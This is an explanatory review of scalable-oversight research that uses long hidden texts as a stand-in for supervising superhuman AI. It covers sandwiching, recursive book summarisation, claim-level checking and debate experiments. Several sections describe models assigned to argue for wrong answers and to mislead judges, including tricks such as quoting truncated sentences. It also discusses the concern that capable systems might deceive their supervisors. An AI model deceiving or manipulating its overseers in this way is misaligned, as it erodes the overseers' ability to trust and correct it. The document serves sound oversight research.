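# Long texts as a test of human oversight: can supervising a model that has read more than you stand in for supervising a superhuman one?

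## Why use long texts to study the supervision of superhuman AI?

Scalable oversight is an area of AI safety research that develops methods for a weaker supervisor to give accurate feedback to a more capable AI system. Developers need such methods because of how they train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Once a model has learned to predict text, people rate or compare its answers, and further training makes answers like the well-rated ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. It depends heavily on the judge, the person (or, in many experiments, the weaker model) who decides whether an answer is right. A judge who can't tell good answers from bad ones will reward answers that merely look good, and the model will learn to produce more of them.

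People rarely have trouble judging a short email written by an AI. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the harder case of an AI that writes a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. People who don't understand the science can't tell whether the report is correct, so they can't give feedback that would improve the next one. More generally, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) state in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that if developers keep using human feedback, it has to stay accurate even as AI systems reach and then pass the level of human experts.

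Superhuman ability doesn't always make a model hard to supervise. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that probably plays moves top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. They don't need to, because the result of the game supplies an exact training signal. Cotra is concerned with "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or summarising research, for which no formula scores the output. Her running example is health advice from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. GPT-3 had absorbed far more about symptoms and remedies than the average person answering questions on Reddit, yet by default it wrote like a random internet user. The problem is how people who know less medicine than the model can get its best advice, and how they can tell when they have it.

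### Testing supervision without an answer key

An experimenter tests an oversight method by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. If no human can answer a question, the experimenter has no known answer to compare the verdict with, and would not notice if the judge were confident and wrong.

Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way around this. The experimenter picks a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts, then looks for a method that lets the less capable group reproduce the experts' judgments, which serve as the correct answers. Cotra suggested having people who can't code train a model to write short functions, with software engineers as the standard to match, or having people who know very little economics or physics train a model to answer long questions in the field. Cotra also suggested French–English translation, supervised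 by people who speak only one of the two languages and perhaps have a dictionary.

At the time nobody had quite done this. The closest example Cotra could cite was a 2020 project that trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries became better than the posters' own, but they didn't really exceed what the human raters could evaluate. Supervision comes under strain only when a model writes better than people can judge.

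Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a protocol and ran a simplified first version of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In the full protocol, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task well. They can't use any help from experts, including textbooks written by experts. Experts then judge the result, and the researchers revise the oversight method and start again.

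In the experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that the researchers knew to be unreliable. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of high-school to professional-level exam questions, on which the assistant had a good deal of specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. The others came from QuALITY and were about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes with each story, while the assistant was given the full text. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of live experts.

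| Who answered | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The model alone, at its best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

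People using a flawed assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone, by about ten points or more in each case. They still did worse than the experts, and they became overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on 88% of the story questions and 81% of the exam questions. Bowman and colleagues say that results like these don't justify using the method where the stakes are high.

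There were other compromises. The researchers told participants the right answer after every question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could expect, and each task rested on 100 questions per condition and four people. (They had hired five for each. One in each group did so well without help that the researchers left that person's results out.)

Michael argues that if an oversight method lifts a non-expert to expert performance in a sandwiching experiment, that is evidence that an expert using the same method could get reliable superhuman performance. Bowman and colleagues want methods that succeed on the first attempt, without experts to catch mistakes at the end, and they want to see this across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. Michael's inference assumes that a method that works for non-experts will also work for experts seeking superhuman performance, where nobody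 can check the results. No sandwiching experiment can confirm this directly, but a long run of successes would make it easier to believe.

Even the first step may be hard. A commenter under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* compared it to a business owner who knows no law and hires a lawyer to draw up a contract, when the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter argued that although people have had centuries to practise this, an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually still get a much better contract.

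### Withholding a text

Sandwiching needs non-experts, experts and a model whose ability falls between theirs, but models keep improving. Michael says that repeatable test settings are quite difficult to devise. Another early commenter under Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding some of the relevant facts. The experiment by Bowman and colleagues uses a five-minute time limit. Most later work withholds facts, using reading comprehension tasks. In such a hidden-text experiment, the model reads a story of perhaps 5,000 to 8,000 words, the judge never sees it, and someone who has read it plays the expert.

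Using texts is attractive because anyone who reads English well can become an "expert" on a short story in half an hour and still serve as an uninformed judge for a story they haven't read. The experimenter also controls exactly what the judge sees.

But the design creates an information gap between the model and the judge, which is a difference in what the two have read (papers often call it "information asymmetry"). A skill gap, or "capability asymmetry", is a difference in what they can work out from the same information. If the model has read a novel that the judge hasn't opened, the judge can close the information gap with enough time to read it. But a judge who has every line of a physics derivation and can't follow it has a skill gap, and more time may not help at all.

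Debate is one of two protocols that recur in this research. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can settle a question they couldn't have answered alone. When the text is hidden from the judge, both debaters can quote from it, and software confirms for the judge that each quote appears in it.

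Debate is compared with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that the experimenter has assigned to it. The assigned answer is right half the time, and the judge questions the model before deciding. Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as a simulated worst case of training by human feedback, in which the feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

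### How much more a model can read

Length makes an information gap without anyone having to hide anything. Language models read text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a window of one million tokens with about 750,000 words for its model Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 240 words a minute, a person needs

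750,000 ÷ 240 = 3,125 minutes, or about 52 hours,

to read that much once, without stopping to take notes or go back over anything. That is more than a full working week.

This figure is rough. Bowman and colleagues estimate that reading 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes, or about 170 to 330 words a minute, so the total could be anywhere from 38 to 75 hours. The number of words per token also varies. Anthropic's newer models split text into smaller tokens, so a million tokens is only about 555,000 words, which would take 39 hours to read at the speed used for the original figure. According to the website AI Toolbox, this applies to Claude Fable 5.1 and the other current Claude models.

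Context windows of about this size are now common. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million tokens for the model, which was released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. At three quarters of a word per token, that input is some 690,000 words, or 48 hours of reading. AI Toolbox reports about a million tokens for all of Google's Gemini 4 models. A text has to be somewhat shorter than the full window because, as Anthropic notes, the model's answer and any reasoning before it also count towards the limit.

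The usual hidden-text experiment is tiny by comparison. A 5,000-word story fills less than one per cent of a million-token window. The judge is at a disadvantage because the experimenter has withheld the story, which the judge could otherwise have read easily. A 750,000-word text hardly needs to be withheld, because few people will spend 52 hours reading it to check one answer.

### Four conditions for a valid stand-in

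Whether any of this teaches us about superhuman AI depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real problem. Four conditions seem necessary.

The model must know more than the judge. A large context window doesn't guarantee this, because a model can take in a text without making good use of it. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the assistant had the full story and still answered at best 67% of the questions correctly on its own, well ahead of people who had five minutes with the story but far behind people who had read all of it. The gap can also disappear if the judge reads fast enough. One of the participants excluded from the results, apparently an exceptional speed-reader, scored 89% on the stories without help.

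A longer text makes the gap between model and judge more convincing, but it also makes it harder for the experimenter to establish the right answers, which the experiment requires. Writing an answer key for a short story takes one person half an hour. For a text that fills a modern context window, it takes more than a week, and probably weeks of work from several people, since readers of a long and complicated text will disagree.

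The model must also be able to mislead the judge. Much of the concern about superhuman systems is that they might deceive their supervisors, or that training might teach them to, and a method that copes with honest mistakes could fail badly against deliberate deception. The assistant in the 2022 experiment was trained to be helpful and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, although participants sometimes believed its errors when it sounded confident. Debate and consultancy add deliberate persuasion by assigning a model to argue for the wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues count this as an advantage for sandwiching, because even a normally well-behaved model will then make the most persuasive case it can for something false.

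The last condition, and the one the argument depends on most, is that methods that work here also work for other kinds of gap. All three of Cotra's examples involved people who lacked a skill, such as coding or French. A hidden text replaces that with a lack of information, so we now have to extrapolate both from non-experts to experts and beyond, and from missing information to missing ability. Kenton and colleagues object to the second step because hiding the text limits the judge artificially, whereas superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They want experiments with gaps like those as well. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides from 2023, Bowman raises a related worry, that the simplest argument for an answer might be too complex for any judge. This problem rarely arises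 with a hidden short story, because the judge can read the relevant paragraph once somebody points to it.

The 2022 results weakly suggest that it matters whether people lack time or expertise. On the stories, where participants mainly lacked reading time, the assistant's help closed about 63% of the distance between a person alone and the expert estimate. On the exam questions, where they lacked expertise, it closed about 55%. With votes combined, the figures are 83% and 50%. However, four people per task is far too few to be conclusive, and the two sets of questions differ in many other ways.

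## Can people judge a summary of a book they have not read?

Checking a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI looked for a way around this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly fiction, using feedback from people who hadn't read them. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and the labellers, people hired to write and compare summaries, needed over 12 hours on average to read one. The labellers had less information than the model only because the books were long, and nobody asked the model to mislead them.

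### Summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues used recursive task decomposition, which splits a task too big for people to judge into smaller tasks they can judge, and splits those again where necessary. For a book, a program cuts the text into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each, or roughly 450 words. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group as if it were ordinary text, which leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book. The program joins these in groups of up to eight, the model summarises each group, and one more round usually produces a single summary.

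The steps form a tree, with the passages at the bottom and the final summary at the top. At each step the model's input also includes summaries of earlier parts of the book, to give some indication of who the characters are. A whole book would not fit in the input, because GPT-3's context window was only 2,048 tokens.

The labellers could work on any step in the tree. They saw the same input as the model and either wrote their own summary or chose the better of two that the model had written. The model first learned to imitate the labellers' summaries. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a second model that predicted which summaries the labellers would prefer.

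Labellers looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, but they judged each summary only against its direct input. At most steps above the bottom of the tree, that input was a string of summaries written by a model. If one of those summaries was wrong, a faithful summary of them would repeat the error, and a careful labeller would approve the result.

Wu and colleagues write that a labeller would ideally judge each summary against the part of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as an aid and going back to the original text when something looked confusing. They used the simpler method instead because their models couldn't take in enough text, and because the alternative would have complicated both the software and the labellers' job.

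The simpler version has one great advantage, which is that the human effort per judgment barely depends on how long the book is. A labeller took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. Across the tree, writing one summary or comparing three generally took 10 to 15 minutes. The direct route takes 12 hours of reading plus an hour of writing:

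13 × 60 ÷ 15 = 52.

That agrees with the researchers' estimate that the direct route takes over 50 times more labour per data point. The labour that produced 100,000 summaries and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books. But the estimate assumes that each reading yields one data point. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one reader could write several summaries of the same book, although their contractors found it hard to make them distinct. A reader could also compare many pairs of model summaries after one reading, which would narrow the gap further.

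### What readers of the books thought

To test whether the method worked, the researchers needed people who had read the books. They took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers, and assigned two labellers to each. Both labellers read the whole book and each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model-written summaries was better.

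Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Readers sometimes gave human summaries the same scores, but the model's summaries were far worse on average.

The choice of new books matters because a model may already know an old one. When Wu and colleagues gave their model a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which summarised 25 classics once from memory and once with the full text. The summaries written with the full text were usually more complete, but for a few books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, some of those written from memory were judged more complete. The judges were AI models that compared only completeness, but the result still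 makes any test on classics suspect.

Readers did find feedback from people who hadn't read the books useful. The largest model trained with reinforcement learning did significantly better on whole books than the same-sized model that had only imitated labellers' summaries, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the reinforcement learning model had also been trained on considerably more data. The feedback also carried over from one part of a book to the rest. A model trained only on the first subtree, which consists of the first 10 to 13 passages of a book and the one summary that combines them, summarised entire books about as well as a model trained on the full tree.

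This could save labellers' time, but it also means that feedback on the upper levels of the tree brought no gain. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this and don't rule out a bug. They suspect, among other things, that labellers' judgments got worse higher up the tree, since labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. If so, human feedback was least reliable at the levels furthest from the original text.

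Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any individual step, as one would expect if errors accumulate. Suppose facts pass through four levels of summary and each level garbles one in ten. A labeller at each level would see a summary that was 90% accurate, but only about 66% (0.9⁴) of the facts would reach the top intact. A summary of the book can therefore be poor even when every step is rated highly.

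### Why errors pass unnoticed

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, and anyone who has read the chapter knows this is an invitation to dance. The model had only the passage and its own summaries of earlier ones, and it summarised the request as one for "her hand in marriage". A labeller with the same few hundred words could easily miss the mistake. At the next level, the labeller sees a summary that includes a proposal among the events and doesn't mention the dance.

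Better labellers might catch some mistakes of this sort, but other failures involve no mistake at any one step. In a mystery, a detail in an early chapter may look trivial until the last one, and a good summary of the early chapter will leave it out. By the time the detail turns out to matter, neither the model nor the labeller can see it. Wu and colleagues also describe a book in which love or resentment builds up through signs spread across many chapters. Each sign is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they make up one of the main themes, which the final summary could miss even if every step were done perfectly. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn where to divide a task instead of following a fixed rule, but they doubt that this would solve every case.

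Readers of the 40 books found many problems of both kinds. Their most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters and gave one person's actions to another. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over the survivors. The model's summary said that a character called Mo died, but later placed Mo at a wedding. Someone who hadn't read the book might notice that contradiction, but would have no way of knowing that Finn was the one who died.

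The tree of summaries helps people check isolated facts. A person who doubts one can trace it through the lower summaries to the original passage in minutes, while reading the book takes half a day. The model can also be given the source text again. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, report that merging summaries can amplify false statements, and that Llama 3.1 models produced better summaries of legal and narrative texts when relevant parts of the source were added back. Wu and colleagues had wanted something similar for their labellers.

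### Checking one claim at a time

OpenAI's readers gave each summary an overall score, and people don't apply such scores very consistently. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people are more consistent when they judge smaller units. The texts were much shorter than books. They were science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and biomedical papers of about 3,000. When people judged summaries clause by clause instead of all at once, the typical spread between their scores (the standard deviation, on a 100-point scale) fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the papers. Judging a random half of the clauses produced much the same ranking of the summaries as judging all of them.

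People can save time by checking only part of a summary. Krishna and colleagues also tried to reduce how much of the source they had to read. They planted errors in summaries of the stories and highlighted the source sentences that seemed most relevant to each clause. People made the right call 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the sentences by hand. Accuracy was already high without highlights, so there wasn't much room for improvement. But the researchers also questioned five people who had used highlights to check model-written summaries, and nearly all said they needed to read the whole document first. False claims took the most work to check, because people had to search the entire text to feel confident that nothing supported the claim.

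For a full-length novel, this kind of checking looks prohibitively expensive. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this expense by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The 26 books were published in 2023 or 2024 and averaged 121,000 tokens. Five models summarised them, using a method much like OpenAI's, and GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers, who could also search the text, marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They also commented on each summary as a whole.

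| Model | Tokens of the book read at a time | Claims faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | up to 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 52.0% |

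Claude 3 Opus did much better than the rest, but with about 23 claims in a typical summary, about two per summary still weren't fully supported by the book. Across all five models, only five summaries had every claim marked as faithful. GPT-4 Turbo could often take in most of a novel at once, but its summaries were no more faithful than those of GPT-4, which read the novel in short pieces. Both long-context models did make fewer mistakes about the order of events.

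Half of the unfaithful claims took some indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary, a character called Patricia confronts another called June. The reader objected that this never happens, which is easy to say after reading the novel but hard to establish from any one page. Sweeping claims were hard to cite evidence for, even when readers knew at once whether they were true. One reader said that 20 or 30 quotations might support such a claim, and another said that the proper citation would be the whole book.

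A judge who hasn't read the text has even more trouble with omissions, because nothing in the summary reveals them. Readers said that between a third and two thirds of the summaries left out key events, depending on the model. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries also dwelt on the ending at the expense of the beginning.

Each reader received $200 for about 11 hours' work on five summaries of one book, or $40 per summary. Those hours exclude reading the book, which they had already done for fun. At the same hourly rate, paying someone to read the novel first for 12 hours would add nearly $220 per book and more than double the cost.

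### Newer models and the limits of human judges

Summaries have improved since then, but people still prefer those written by humans when they can compare them with the source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summary won 66% to 90% of its pairings, depending on the model. It scored higher for faithfulness and for how much information it contained, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence.

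This result is awkward for oversight because the models are already ahead on coherence, the quality that people can judge without having read the text. A judge who sees only the summaries might well choose the wrong one. The figures pool five sets of documents, only one of which consists of extremely long texts, so they don't give an error rate for books.

People can miss errors in a summary even when they have the source. Researchers generally count a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people pass a summary when most of it is right. They had five AI models check summaries sentence by sentence, and looked at those that people had labelled faithful. In 2% to 40% of these, depending on the dataset, all five models flagged at least one sentence. A person then rechecked 78 of the disputed sentences against the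 source and confirmed that 61 were wrong. The summaries were largely of news articles, and most were two to four sentences long. People who grade a longer summary of a whole novel have more sentences to keep in mind, so their overall scores probably hide more errors. This is another reason to prefer claim-by-claim checks like those of Kim and colleagues.

### Leaving the checking to a model

If reading the book takes people too long, perhaps another model can read it for them. Kim and colleagues tried this on seven of the novels in their study, with 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. Their best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its context window, did well on the faithful claims but poorly on the unfaithful ones, where its F1 score was 0.58 out of 1. This score combines the share of unfaithful claims that a checker catches with the share of the claims it flags that are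 in fact unfaithful.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on unfaithful claims when it had only the quotations that human readers had cited as evidence, compared with 0.39 when it had the whole book. The quotations were relevant, but many were short and made little sense out of context. The scores are imprecise because there were only 69 unfaithful claims, but they suggest that a judge given genuine, relevant quotations can still be unable to tell whether a claim is faithful.

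Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, had more success by asking for short summaries that answered specific questions. They divided 16 recent novels into chunks of 4,000 tokens and wrote questions about particular chunks. The summarising model read the whole book, but the automatic checker compared each answer only with the chunk the question came from. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts over 90% of the time, at as little as a twenty-fifth of the cost of an existing automatic method that needs the full book. The saving depends on knowing in advance which chunk contains the answer, and no single chunk is enough to check a claim about how a friendship changes over 30 chapters.

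Without that help, checking is still difficult. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can tell if summaries of long stretches of fiction, in Chinese and English, contain false statements. Half of the summaries do. Scores are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on sound and flawed summaries, so guessing gives 50%. When the text grew from 16,000 tokens to about 100,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 76% to 67% and GPT-5.2 from 79% to 74%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 79% to 83%. The longest length had only 100 summaries, so each score there could be off by seven to nine points.

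The researchers also had some models check a summary in small segments, each against the most relevant part of the text, and pass it only if every segment passed. At the longest length, GPT-5.2's accuracy barely changed, going from 74% to 75%. The accuracy of an older model, DeepSeek V3, fell from 67% to 50%, no better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a checker that often misjudges individual segments will make a mistake somewhere in nearly every summary once there are enough segments.

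Training on several thousand examples from the same benchmark raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 48% to 76% at the longest length. But the researchers had planted many of the errors in both the training examples and the test by having a model rewrite correct human summaries. A checker may learn to recognise these alterations and still miss the mistakes that a summariser makes on its own, or those it would make if it were trying to fool the checker.

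## Can a judge who has not seen a text find the right answer from a debate about it?

The models that summarised novels made many mistakes, but nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. In a debate about a text the judge has not seen, one of the two debaters always argues for a wrong answer. The main experiments of this kind take their questions from QuALITY, the dataset that also supplied the story questions in the 2022 sandwiching experiment.

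### Questions about short stories

For *QuALITY* (2021), Pang, Parrish and colleagues wanted questions that a careful reader could answer but a skimmer couldn't. They hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole text and wrote ten four-option multiple-choice questions about it. Writers earned a bonus for questions that people got wrong when rushed but right when they had time.

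To find out which questions those were, five people tried each one under a time limit. They read the question and the answers, had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and then had five more seconds to choose. Another three to five people read the whole text and answered with no time limit. They also noted whether the question had a single best answer and which wrong answer was the most tempting. The researchers dropped questions that most of these untimed readers found unclear or on which no answer won a majority. They classed 3,360 of the remaining 6,737 as hard because most of the timed group got them wrong.

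Three new readers then answered each question in a sample, without a time limit. Their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others.

The time limit filters out questions that a keyword search could answer, but a hard question doesn't necessarily depend on the whole story. Readers rated hard questions as needing a third of the text or more only 26% of the time. *L-Eval* (2023), a test for long-context models that reused some of the stories, found that most QuALITY questions could be solved by extracting paragraphs.

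Debate experiments usually keep only hard questions about science fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, which judges are unlikely to have read. They also cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. At the reading speed used earlier, that takes

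7,000 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 22 minutes.

The judge could easily read a story in that time if the experimenter allowed it.

### Verified quotes and two baselines

If debaters could say anything about a story the judge has not read, the one defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right. Khan and colleagues point out that the judge could not detect this, so they checked the debaters' quotations against the story.

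A debater marks each quotation, and a program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. The judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations.

The program checks only that the quoted words appear in the text. If a character says, "I never believed that Tom was the thief," a debater could quote "Tom was the thief" and the program would verify it. The judge has to rely on the other debater to supply the rest of the sentence.

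Researchers measure how much a debate helps by comparing it with two baselines. The unaided baseline is the judge's accuracy with only the question and the possible answers. The reader baseline is the accuracy of a judge who has the full text. The gap recovered is the share of the distance between them that a protocol closes:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided baseline) ÷ (reader baseline − unaided baseline).

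At 0% the judge does no better than without the arguments, and at 100% does as well as someone who has read the story.

### Debates between people

Early results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had freelance writers read each story and argue for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three short passages as evidence. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question and could look at the story during that time, so the experiment didn't really hide the text. Workers did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the selected passages. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had read the passages had been more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no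 significant difference.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether arguments would help judges more if the writers replied to each other. It added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment, with the option to abstain if they weren't sure. Under the simpler of two scoring schemes, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and passages, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% once they had also seen the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant. The arguments weren't obviously bad, since two people who rated a sample for quality gave it an average above 7 out of 10.

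Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judges. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. After every round, they stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. Consultants had twice as much space per round as each debater, so the total was the same as in a debate.

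Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the consultancies. By the end of a debate, the judge had seen quotations that made up only about 3.5% of the story, or less than 1,000 characters.

The judges' confidence tells against consultancy even more than their accuracy does. Michael and colleagues scored each judge as

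log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Somebody who says "50–50" at the start and goes home gets log₂(0.5), which is −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges who talked to a consultant would have scored better by not bothering. Extra rounds cost them only about 0.2 points at most. The rest comes from mistakes they made with high confidence, which a logarithmic score punishes heavily.

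One critic on an internet forum called the headline result weak. The study had four settings, since the researchers had also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant, but they reported only one significant difference in accuracy, at p = 0.04. The critic also doubted whether they had corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers replied that they hadn't, because human debate versus human consultancy was the comparison they had planned and where they expected a difference. They would have liked more data, but each human debate took about two hours of people's time.

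This is a reasonable answer, because a planned comparison doesn't need the same correction as one picked out afterwards. (If all six comparisons between the four settings had counted equally, a standard correction would have required a p-value below about 0.008.) But the estimate is still very imprecise. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 20 percentage points.

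The comparison between debate and consultancy also calls for caution, because the researchers began collecting debates in February but only developed the consultancy baseline in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. This could have affected the results, since judges' accuracy varied a lot. The two best judges, both researchers on the project, were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, which leaves the other judges at about 79%. The researchers take this as a sign that more careful judges would get more out of debate. That may be true, but these two judges also knew the experiment better than the others did, which could explain some of their accuracy.

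With GPT-4 arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no real difference. GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also less deceptive as a consultant, fooling the judge 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for people. Judges did better when GPT-4 consultants argued for the wrong answer than when they argued for the right one, perhaps because a clumsy argument was a strong clue that the answer was wrong.

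Debate didn't work for Parrish and colleagues but did for Michael and colleagues, who suggest three reasons for the difference. Their debates could always go on for another round, so debaters had to expect a reply to every claim. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on what the debaters showed them. Later experiments let us test the first two explanations.

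### Debates between models

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained two versions of Claude 2 together, one as a debater and one as a judge. The debater wrote an argument for each answer without seeing the opposing argument. Training rewarded the argument that the judge preferred and penalised the other, while the judge learned from the correct answers.

On 500 questions not used in the training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which got the same training but saw only the questions and answers, stayed at about 67%. The arguments therefore raised accuracy by around 6 points before training and 11 points after it. The second judge had no information about the story but still scored far above the 50% expected from guessing. Either the wording of the answers gave something away or Claude 2 remembered some of the texts, many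 of which are freely available online.

Khan and colleagues ran much larger experiments, with language models as the debaters and both models and people as judges. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater had up to 150 words per round and each consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument, which takes about four minutes. The strongest debater was GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16, a procedure in which the model wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model that couldn't see the story picked the most convincing.

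The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with each other and explained their decisions best, without checking whether their answers were correct. The judges received no feedback during the main test. In this respect, the experiment is closer to the real problem than those of Bowman and colleagues or Michael and colleagues, whose participants learned the correct answer after every question. The main test had 47 questions and 953 human judgments.

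| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (from the QuALITY study) |

Both human and AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy. For the human judges, the difference was clear when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Consultancy barely helped the AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, because the judge tended to believe whatever the consultant argued.

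People also knew fairly well when to trust their own verdicts. They gave 65% of their verdicts on debate transcripts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Pooling the verdicts of up to six people on each question, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Someone who wants to use debate to train a model may find these confidence ratings more useful than the average accuracy, since they could throw away the doubtful cases.

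### How much of the gap did debate close?

For the AI judge, all the numbers come from the same experiment:

(75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 ÷ 44.5 ≈ 62%.

Khan and colleagues report about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions. The same calculation gives only 13% for consultancy.

For people, the result depends on which reader baseline one uses. With the 89% in the table,

(88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60) = 28 ÷ 29 ≈ 97%,

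and a debate seems to be practically as good as reading the story. But nobody gave the stories to these judges. The 89% comes from the QuALITY study, whose readers had four answers to choose from and faced the whole hard subset. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so they regard 89% as a lower bound. If readers would score 100% on these questions, then

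(88 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 28 ÷ 40 = 70%,

and debate leaves nearly a third of the gap open.

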